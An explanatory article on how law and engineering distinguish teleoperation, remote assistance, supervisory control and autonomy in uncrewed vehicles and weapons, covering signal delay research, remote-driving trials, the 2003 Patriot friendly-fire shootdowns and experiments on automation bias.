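# When law and policy treat teleoperation and autonomy as the same thing

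## What teleoperation and autonomy are, and how rules sort them

In teleoperation, a person who is not on board controls a machine's movements moment by moment over a communications link. In autonomy, the machine performs a stated task, including the decisions within it, without human input while the task lasts. Uncrewed cars, ships, aircraft and weapons use both, and some switch between them during a single trip. Some lawmakers put every uncrewed machine into one category, while others write separate rules for the remote driver and the software.

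A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat might be driven entirely by its software for the first ten minutes of a trip. Then it stops behind a van, and the software sends a query to a worker in an operations centre, who looks through the car's cameras and replies that the van is parked and the car may pass. The software plans a path and drives on. Later the car gets stuck in a dead end, and a remote worker takes over the steering and drives it out. Something similar to this last stage happened in Houston in May 2026, after a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential road. A remote operator trying to recover the car drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, as Electrek reported in *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

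At every stage, someone on the pavement would see a car moving with no driver in it. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a trained human driver inside a car-seat costume and let 67 people encounter the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Their driver sat in the car rather than in a distant office, but the difference isn't visible from outside. A police officer or an injured cyclist can't tell by looking either, and has to learn from the operating company who or what was driving.

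### Who plans, who acts and who watches

The terms have no settled meanings. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a framework by German engineers, psychologists and industry researchers, notes that "remote management" includes remote driving in an informal United Nations document but excludes it in an academic survey. The framework uses "teleoperation" for every kind of remote work on a vehicle's motion. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, is the main technical vocabulary for road vehicles. It avoids "teleoperation" because the literature does not define the word consistently. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing laws, because the broad sense groups together arrangements that lawmakers may want to keep apart.

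Teleoperation of a road vehicle is remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. In remote assistance, a distant person answers a question or suggests a route while the machine keeps control of its movements. J3016 gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees on the camera that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In supervisory control, a person sets the goal and watches, ready to step in, while the machine does the continuous work. A small-scale example is the parking feature that runs only while the owner, standing outside the car, holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the car's path, the owner lets go of the button and the car stops.

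| Arrangement | Who plans the movement | Who works the controls | Who must watch continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The distant person, sometimes following a path that the machine proposes | The distant person | The distant person |
| Remote assistance | The machine, using a person's information or suggestion | The machine | The machine, and also the person if the advice takes it outside the conditions it was built for |
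| Supervisory control | The person sets the goal; the machine works out the details | The machine, until the person steps in | The person |
| Autonomy | The machine, within its task | The machine | The machine |

The hardest boundary to place is the one between remote driving and remote assistance. Shi and colleagues draw it according to which of three stages of the vehicle's driving software handles the remote person's input. At the "sense" stage, the software works out where the car is, what surrounds it and where those objects are heading. At the "plan" stage, it picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. At the "act" stage, it sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The remote person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if the input goes to the act stage.

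The operator's workstation is therefore not enough to determine which mode is in use. Suppose a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road that may be a shadow. A remote worker uses a steering wheel and pedals and believes she is driving the car over the patch. The car's software could use her input only as information that the patch is harmless, and then plan and execute its own path. She would then be a remote assistant, even though she was using a steering wheel.

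This test is clear for engineers but hard to apply without access to the software. Waymo says that its staff never drive its cars remotely. Electrek noted that the company also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles, though Waymo says the tool has not been used outside training. Whether that counts as driving depends on how the car handles the prompt, which nobody can see from the street or on the agent's screen.

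The stage at which advice enters is also a poor guide to how much harm bad advice can do. A remote assistant who tells a car that the way is clear may cause it to disregard an object it had correctly detected. To allow for this, Shi and colleagues say the assistant has to keep watching once the advice takes the car beyond the conditions its designers planned for, because the car's own collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. Within those conditions, the assistant need not watch the car carry out the manoeuvre. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At that ratio, assistants cannot watch the whole fleet continuously, so the arrangement is safe only if the cars seldom need watching.

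### Autonomy belongs to a task

SAE International's six levels of driving automation describe the feature engaged at a given moment rather than a fixed property of the vehicle, and SAE recommends against the phrase "autonomous car". At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also deals with its own failures, within set conditions of place, weather or speed, and Level 5 removes those limits. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, all of which its owner may switch off.

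A system can also reach a high level by doing an easy task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get onto the track. The "driving task" in J3016 excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so somebody still has to tell even a Level 4 taxi where to go.

Remote driving has no level of its own. J3016 states that "remote driving is not driving automation", and BSI (2023), the British standards body, says the same in its own terms. The levels measure how much of the driving a system has taken over from a human, and moving the human to another building does not change that amount. A car that a worker steers from a control room, with no automated feature engaged, is therefore at Level 0. The taxi in the example above drops from Level 4 to Level 0 when the remote worker takes the controls, although a passer-by could not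 see the change. The two bodies differ on what "remote" means. BSI requires the driver to be beyond visual line of sight of the vehicle, whereas SAE International counts the owner with the key fob as a remote driver, even if he is sitting in the back seat.

The levels cause trouble when lawmakers borrow them because the levels and the human roles both come from a system's design. A level expresses the manufacturer's design intention, and no test or set of tests can establish it conclusively. Someone who is supposed to stand by for a Level 3 system is still the "fallback-ready user" in J3016's terms even if they have fallen asleep. An investigator can tell from the level who was supposed to be paying attention, but has to find out separately whether anyone was.

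Under SAE International's levels, a feature that relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over when it fails is Level 3, however well it drives the rest of the time. Whether a company can claim Level 4 therefore depends partly on what its remote workers do, and the company is the one that knows what they do. SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal and attaches no requirements to them.

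### Delay, lost links and inattention

Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and the operator's seeing it, plus the delay before the operator's command takes effect. Motional, a self-driving car company, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to worker and 80 milliseconds back, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on remote staff at seven American companies. A car moving at 30 mph would travel about five metres in those 0.38 seconds, before adding any time for human reaction. At 2 mph, the speed of the Houston crash, it would travel about 34 centimetres. Delay is a much more direct problem for an operator who is steering than for one who is answering a question about a stationary car, and researchers have run experiments to find how much delay remote drivers can tolerate.

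A lost link is the state of a remotely controlled machine whose communications have failed or become too poor to use. The German expert report *Research Needs in Teleoperation* treats the connection as an essential part of teleoperation. Without it, a teleoperated vehicle has no driver and a remotely assisted vehicle has no adviser. A machine's fallback is what it does by itself when the link is lost. Several of the companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over to the side of the road if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. A cruder fallback is to stop in the lane. Both require some automation on board, so even a machine that a person steers the rest of the time needs a little autonomy.

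Situational awareness is the operator's grasp of what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. A remote driver builds it from camera images and whatever else the link carries, without the feel of the vehicle. Tesla described the Houston stump as "hidden". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. It is a greater risk for supervisors than for remote drivers, whose lapses in attention have an immediate, visible effect. Experimenters have studied it in people whose job is mostly to watch. J3016 mentions user-monitoring systems as a remedy for over-reliance, chiefly at Levels 2 and 3, where a person must still be ready but has less and less to do.

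### Three ways to write the rule

A legislator can put everything uncrewed into one category. The rule then depends on whether a person is on board, which anyone can check, and a company cannot escape it by renaming its drivers "assistants". But the category doesn't distinguish a vehicle with a remote driver from one that drives itself, which is why SAE International rejects the word "unmanned". American crash reports can lose the same information. Tesla filed the Houston crash among its automated-driving incidents, where one data field identifies the operator as remote. In two earlier crashes, a remote operator had also taken over and hit a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other, but Electrek found that Tesla had not marked either as remote operation in that field. The public learned of the operators' role only when Tesla released the written narratives.

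Separate categories avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues explain that Germany has had a legal role since 2021 for the person who answers requests from a self-driving vehicle, and that a separate, temporary ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025. Each role can then carry duties that suit it, such as rules on fatigue and eyesight for remote drivers, which would make no sense for software. But this works only if it is clear which category applies at a given moment, and a machine can switch categories mid-trip.

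The remaining approach assigns duties to particular functions, whatever the vehicle as a whole is called. For instance, a rule might limit the delay for anyone who influences a vehicle's motion over a network, and limit how many machines one person may supervise. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has announced a bill of roughly this kind. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it will set standards for where remote workers sit, how much delay their connection may have, what qualifications they need and what their companies must report. The announcement contains no thresholds, and they will be hard to choose. The senator's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote assistance. A function-based rule must still distinguish steering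 from advising wherever the two need different limits.

Whichever approach a law takes, five questions help identify the human oversight it secures: who decides, what information they have, how much time they have, what happens if the link is lost, and who is held responsible for harm. These questions apply to ships and missiles as well as taxis. In the Houston crash, the operator decided where the car went, saw the slope but apparently not the stump, and had time to stop because the car was moving at walking pace. Tesla's account of the crash does not cover what the car would have done if the link had failed on the grass.

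The label matters most in deciding who is responsible for harm. In its narrative, Tesla describes the automated system as "being supported remotely" when the car left the road, which is the language of assistance, but in a data field of the same filing it lists a remote operator. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman objects to how many companies use that language. They say that their assistants only give hints on demand and have no role in safety because they are not driving. He argues that this leaves nobody accountable.

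## What signal delay does to a remote operator

Holding a remote driver responsible for a crash is fair only if the driver had a real chance of preventing it. Signal delay reduces that chance because the driver sees the road late and the car responds late to the driver's commands.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a child steps off the kerb in front of a remotely driven car. At 30 frames a second, the camera can take up to 33 milliseconds to capture the next frame. A computer in the car compresses the frame, the mobile network and the internet carry it to the operator's building, and another computer decompresses it and displays it on a monitor. Engineers call the delay up to this point "glass-to-glass" latency, after the lens and the screen. The operator then takes about a second to notice the child and move a foot to the brake. The pedal signal travels back over the network, and the brakes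 take a moment to engage.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) timed several of these stages on a Kia Soul in Luxembourg City, using a commercial 5G network and an ordinary smartphone as the car's modem. Glass-to-glass video latency averaged 202 milliseconds and sometimes passed 300. A command and the car's reply together took 47 milliseconds. The network accounted for about 28 milliseconds of a round trip, so most of the video delay probably came from capturing, compressing and displaying the pictures. The steering usually responded quickly, but the wheels sometimes took as long as 750 milliseconds to reach the angle the operator had asked for.

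Faster mobile networks will remove only part of the delay. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) ran their driving simulator's video system on a single workstation, with no mobile network, and still measured 413 milliseconds between a turn of the steering wheel and the change on the screen.

Published delay figures are hard to compare because researchers measure delay differently. Some report the one-way delay, some report the round trip, and some report only the delay they added to a system that already had some. A law that set a limit of 300 milliseconds would have to specify which of these it applied to.

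### Braking late and steering late

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. A total signal delay of 0.1 seconds adds about 1.4 metres to the distance it travels before braking starts, 0.3 seconds adds 4.2 metres and 0.5 seconds adds 6.9 metres. These distances are in addition to the distance the car covers while the remote operator reacts.

The car covers the extra few metres at full speed. A driver sitting in the car who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs 27.7 metres to stop and, with luck, stops just short of the child. A remote driver with the same reflexes and brakes is still moving at that point. The third column below shows the remaining speed, which is the square root of 2 × 7 × the extra distance. The last column shows how slowly the remote driver would have to be going to stop within the original 27.7 metres.

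| Signal delay | Extra distance at 50 km/h | Speed left where the driver in the car would have stopped | Speed that would cancel the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 16 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 27 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 35 km/h | 43 km/h |

A fairly small cut in speed makes up for the delay's effect on braking. The effect on steering is harder to fix because steering depends on constant small corrections. If the car drifts to the right, the operator steers left, sees no change yet and steers further left. When both corrections take effect, the car swings too far left and the operator has to steer back to the right.

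### From robot arms to city streets

Engineers first studied the problem with robot arms. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reported an experiment in which people did a simple handling task through a delayed link. Under certain circumstances, the time the task took with delay could be predicted from measurements made without any. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) helped to explain why. Most of the operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a short movement blind, stopped until the picture caught up, then moved again. The extra time depends mainly on the number of waits. A task with five pauses and a two-second delay takes at least ten seconds longer.

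Move-and-wait is safe because nothing happens during the wait. A robot arm in a laboratory can pause between moves, and so can a car creeping out of a dead end, but a car in moving traffic mostly can't.

Shorter delays also do damage, and they do more of it when the task is difficult. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, had eight people move a mouse cursor to targets of different sizes and distances, with lags of 8.3, 25, 75 and 225 milliseconds. Between the shortest lag and the longest, the average movement time rose by 64%, from 911 to 1,493 milliseconds, and the error rate rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. The extra 582 milliseconds is more than twice the lag itself. Their formula for the movement time in milliseconds is

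230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty,

where difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of (distance ÷ target width + 1). A target three widths away has a difficulty of 2, so a lag of 225 milliseconds adds 450. A target 31 widths away has a difficulty of 5, and the same lag adds 1,125. The likely reason is that people aim through a series of corrections and have to see the result of each one before making the next, much as Ferrell's operators did on a larger scale.

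If this holds for driving, delay should matter most in tight spaces at speed, and a simulator experiment found roughly that. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) gives the full results of the experiment, which Neumeier and colleagues first published in 2019. Twenty-eight people drove with no added delay and with added round-trip delays of 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, split equally between the two directions. The simulator itself contributed another 0.067 seconds.

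In a slalom between cones, typical speed fell from 20 km/h to 18 and then 15 as the delay increased, and drivers left their lane more often at the longest delay. On a winding road, their lane-keeping clearly worsened only at the longest delay. The delays made no significant difference when they parked, at about 4 km/h. Drivers rated their workload nearly three times as high at the longest delay as with no delay. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 0.3 seconds is good enough for skilled, trained operators. His participants were ordinary licence holders, so that conclusion is partly an extrapolation.

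Operators may not realise that they are driving with a delay. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) tested 114 people in a driving simulator with total delays of up to 289 milliseconds and did not tell 88 of them that the delay would change. Only three of the 88 mentioned a change in delay. Others blamed their own tiredness, stiff brakes or an oversensitive steering wheel. The researchers also had 18 people drive a real vehicle on a test track with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. At 495 milliseconds, most noticed that something was different, but one noticed nothing. These findings come mainly from interviews and are weak evidence about crash risk, but they are a good reason for remote driving systems to measure delay automatically instead of relying on drivers to report it.

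Crash risk is difficult to measure in small experiments. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive past roadworks, pedestrians and rolling obstacles, with either 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay added to the simulator's existing 413. At the longer delay, the drivers reversed their steering more often. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.7 and 7.6. The paper also reports a faster heart rate at the longer delay, but its table shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

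The most extensive evidence from public roads comes from Las Vegas, where the company Vay runs a car-sharing service with remote drivers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 25 trainees who drove a total of 14,292 kilometres with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 kilometres. Two of those cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports that vehicle control in the same service improved with experience up to about 600 kilometres.

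So people can learn to drive remotely on fairly easy streets. Vay's routes had speed limits of 35 mph or less, and the trainees drove in daylight and dry weather. Hans (who works for Vay) and Adamy didn't vary the delay and left out interventions caused by technical failures, so how much delay remote drivers can tolerate remains unknown. The study also had no comparison group driving the same streets from inside the car.

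### When the delay keeps changing

Drivers can adapt to a constant delay, for example by steering into a bend slightly early. If the delay keeps changing, they no longer know how early to steer. When the picture doesn't change after a command, they can't tell whether the command is late or was too weak.

In *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network* (2017), Liu, Kwak and colleagues tested how signal delay affects remote drivers, using a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track. They first measured delays of 56 to 358 milliseconds on a 4G network during a 22-mile drive. Eleven people then drove the small car with no added delay, with a random delay averaging about 95 milliseconds, and with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds. The random delay doubled their lap times and tripled the number of times they crossed the lane markings. The constant delay, although nearly four times as long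 on average, raised lap times by half and doubled the lane errors. Drivers improved over their five laps with the constant delay but not with the random one. Under random delay, some began to stop and go, which earlier researchers had seen only with constant delays of more than a second.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest holding back every video frame until it is as old as the slowest one, so that the operator sees a smooth picture. Neumeier could not confirm that varying delay is worse than constant delay, but he compared drives on two different roads and warns against reading much into the result. Even if Liu and colleagues are right about steering, their remedy would make the operator react later in an emergency. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.3 metres in 95 milliseconds and 5 metres in 358. Their track had sharp curves but no sudden hazards, so the experiment could not measure this effect.

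### What the cameras leave out

Even with no delay, a remote driver would still know less than a driver in the car. Of the 19 Vay drivers who answered Hans and Adamy's questionnaire, 11 named braking as a challenge, more than named anything else. They had trouble judging distance and speed on a screen, and they couldn't feel the car slow down. One described the difficulty of "figuring out the braking pressure when coming to a stop". A driver in the car feels this through the seat and the pedal without thinking.

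DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), carried out by the German aerospace centre with Delft University of Technology, found that putting the operator on a moving seat had no measurable benefit in slow driving. That may not hold at higher speeds, where there is more motion to feel. In Las Vegas, when drivers braked harshly because they had reacted late to a stop sign or a red light, they had been going faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases.

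Video has other limits besides delay. Fixed cameras can leave gaps at the sides, and an operator can't lean forward to see past a parked van. Distances are also harder to judge on a flat screen. Neumeier asked people to rate video clips of real roads at five levels of quality and say whether they would trust themselves to drive with such a picture. Even at the best quality, most of those who rated the clips of a rainy night and of rain at dusk or dawn said they would not, though only 11 people rated the first clip and 15 the second.

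Poor video can also add delay by slowing the operator's reactions. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues in which the heaviest video compression lengthened operators' reaction times. In their own study, drivers with 300 milliseconds of added delay drove at nearly the same speed as under the best conditions when the video was reasonably sharp, but not when it was heavily compressed. An operator on a weak network may have to accept either a worse picture or a later one. For reasons like these, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation for automated vehicles, warns against assuming that a remote operator can simply replace a standby driver in the car.

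### Why drones had a second crew by the runway

Military drone crews face much longer delays. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down again. Video travels one way and commands travel the other, so the total delay is about half a second before any processing. American crews who flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan from Nevada could face delays of more than a second.

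Signal delay matters little at cruising height. The autopilot holds the course and altitude, there is rarely anything nearby to hit, and the pilot can enter a new heading and wait, which is close to supervisory control. A pilot landing by hand, however, makes constant small corrections for wind and height, and a correction that arrives a second late can make a bounce worse.

The US Air Force traditionally solved this with two crews. One sat near the runway and controlled the take-off over a direct radio link, which has very little delay. That crew handed the aircraft to the crew in Nevada once it was safely in the air, and took it back for the landing. This works well, but it needs extra people and equipment within radio range of the airfield. The Air Force has since added automatic take-off and landing to Reapers, so a distant crew can launch and land them by satellite while the aircraft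 makes the quick corrections itself.

### Remedies that give the car more to do

Car companies can't put a second crew on every street corner, so they are left with lower speeds and better software.

Speed limits have the simplest rationale and fairly good evidence behind them. The parking results in Neumeier's study suggest that even a long delay does little harm at walking pace. Testouri and colleagues recommend staying below 20 km/h with their system, but they based this on delay measurements and did not test how well people drove. A fixed limit will be too strict on a good connection and too lax on a bad one. Neumeier designed an algorithm that recommends a speed based on the current delay, the braking distance, the gap to the car ahead and the sharpness of the next curve. His evidence for it is a calculation for a real route.

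A predictive display draws the car's expected position or path over the delayed picture, so the operator can steer by where the car is about to be. A computer can predict the car's own movement quite well from the commands it has sent, but those commands don't help it predict what a child on the pavement will do. Vay's screens have a simple version, with lines for the planned path and a marker for the stopping distance. One experienced driver told Hans and Adamy about lining the marker up with the stop line. That driver seems to find the aid useful, but the researchers did not compare driving with and without it.

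In shared control, the person steers and software in the car corrects or limits the commands. This helps with obstacles, but the steering commands still arrive late. Another design partly avoids this delay problem by sending the car a series of target positions instead of steering angles, and the car works out how to turn the wheels. In a small trial at 13 km/h, a vehicle controlled this way remained stable and slowed down automatically when its steering could not keep up. The other control methods in the trial did not slow the vehicle in this way. It is not yet known whether the method works at 50 km/h.

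If the car detects the child and brakes automatically, neither the signal delay nor the operator's reaction time adds to the stopping distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has found that ordinary cars with forward-collision warning and automatic braking have about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them. Those cars had drivers on board, so the benefit for remote driving could be larger or smaller. Automatic braking can also activate for an empty bag that the operator has correctly identified as harmless, so designers have to decide whether the operator may override it.

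The car may also need to decide when a person should stop driving it. Hans and Adamy describe a fallback that brings a remotely driven vehicle to a safer state when the delay passes a set threshold. Most of Jernberg and Andersson's uninformed drivers did not recognise a change in delay, so it makes sense to leave this decision to the car.

Remedies for signal delay therefore tend to make remote driving more autonomous. A predictive display leaves the decisions with the operator, but the other remedies can let software cap the speed, begin an emergency stop or choose the steering angle. At some point it becomes doubtful whether the operator is still driving. An operator who sends target positions is a borderline case under the test Shi and colleagues propose, because the answer depends on whether the car must follow her path exactly or may plan a different one.

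## Operators who mostly watch: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on automation bias

As a car's software takes over more of the driving, a remote operator spends less time steering and more time watching. US Army crews have had a similar job since the 1980s operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles to intercept them. The crews work close to their radar, so they don't face the delays that remote drivers do. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing all three people aboard.

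John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode, which is supervisory control, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun.

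Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many friendly aircraft fly, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews began using it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle every step. Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent. He warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, and after the 2003 shootdowns a member of the Army's investigating team told him he had predicted everything.

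### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. Their system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

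This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The computer's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending jet happened to meet them. The crew had few ways to check the classification. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of identification query that all coalition aircraft used.

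The crew could have waited, and the British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. It used "autonomous" to mean that the battery's crew was working without proper links to headquarters, not that the machine was making its own decisions.

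### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

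In Central Command's version, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), investigators found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. The two versions may be partly compatible, since Hawley says the order to bring launchers to ready was in practice an order to fire. But they conflict on what the officer intended and on whether the radar track came from the jet at all.

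In both versions, involving several people did not provide an independent check. The second battery used the same kind of equipment as the first, so its agreement was weaker evidence than the operators thought. The "second look" also failed, because the control meant to give people more time was the one that released the missile.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq launched no more missiles that would have tested the rule.

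### A rare error among thousands of flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

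Patriot's reliability looks very different when measured per sortie than per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But two of the only eleven targets it engaged were friendly, or 18%. A crew could correctly believe that Patriot almost never misclassifies a friendly aircraft and still be wrong to trust a particular alarm.

The board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the air-defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky. It also called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

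Hawley is less hopeful about operators. He thinks that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and that a badly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice. He wants crews to treat the system as fallible and to train on difficult cases instead of the rote drills the Army had relied on. He still favours automatic operation against a large missile attack, because crews who tried to control every shot would be overwhelmed.

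*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents including the Patriot shootdowns, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. The Tornado case supports this, since the crew did not write the overly broad criteria and retraining operators would not have changed them.

### Four kinds of failure

An operator makes an error of commission by following a machine's bad advice. The crew that fired on the Tornado did this, although they had few means of knowing that the advice was bad. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. The nearest example in 2003 involved the Tornado's own aircrew. The aircraft's identification transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and some faults of that kind set off no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without a working transponder, but the aircrew had no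 reason to use them. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, so the episode doesn't show carelessness.

Loss of vigilance is the fading of attention when nothing happens for a long time. It can occur without trust in a machine, as it does in a guard watching an empty field. A general responsible for air-defence training described a Patriot operator's day to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Loss of skill takes longer to develop. An operator who seldom does the task by hand becomes slower to notice a problem and take over. Hawley says the Army made this worse after 1991 by cutting training and putting less experienced people in its Patriot crews.

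A shorter shift may help a bored operator, but not one who has never practised recognising a false alarm. A law that only requires a human to watch doesn't directly address any of these failures.

Operators can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

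### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice, so they can measure over-reliance more directly than accident investigators can. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision aid for a new Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike, far too many for a person to compare unaided.

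Sixty-four engineering students used a printed grid of missiles and targets to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. Each did the task once with the grid alone and once with circles showing the computer's rating of how well each candidate missile fitted. Half the students also received intelligence that the computer had not used and that made its recommendation wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the computer's advice, but overall they were not significantly more accurate. They made more errors when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Some of those errors may have occurred because students in the wrong-advice condition also had to work an extra piece of information into their decision. Cummings and Guerlain say that their test does not establish cause and effect.

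They responded by changing the design so that the computer would still find every missile that could reach the target, a tedious task with a definite answer, but would no longer rank them. They cite a similar conclusion by Sarter and Schroeder, who gave pilots advice about icing. Pilots with correct advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that imperfect systems display the situation without recommending an action.

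### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

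Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of AI increased. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that wears off. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, discusses a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which someone abandons a right answer for the machine's wrong one.

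Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets switched 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. In both groups, people switched most often when the advice came from an AI system described as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in such systems was closer to what the systems deserved.

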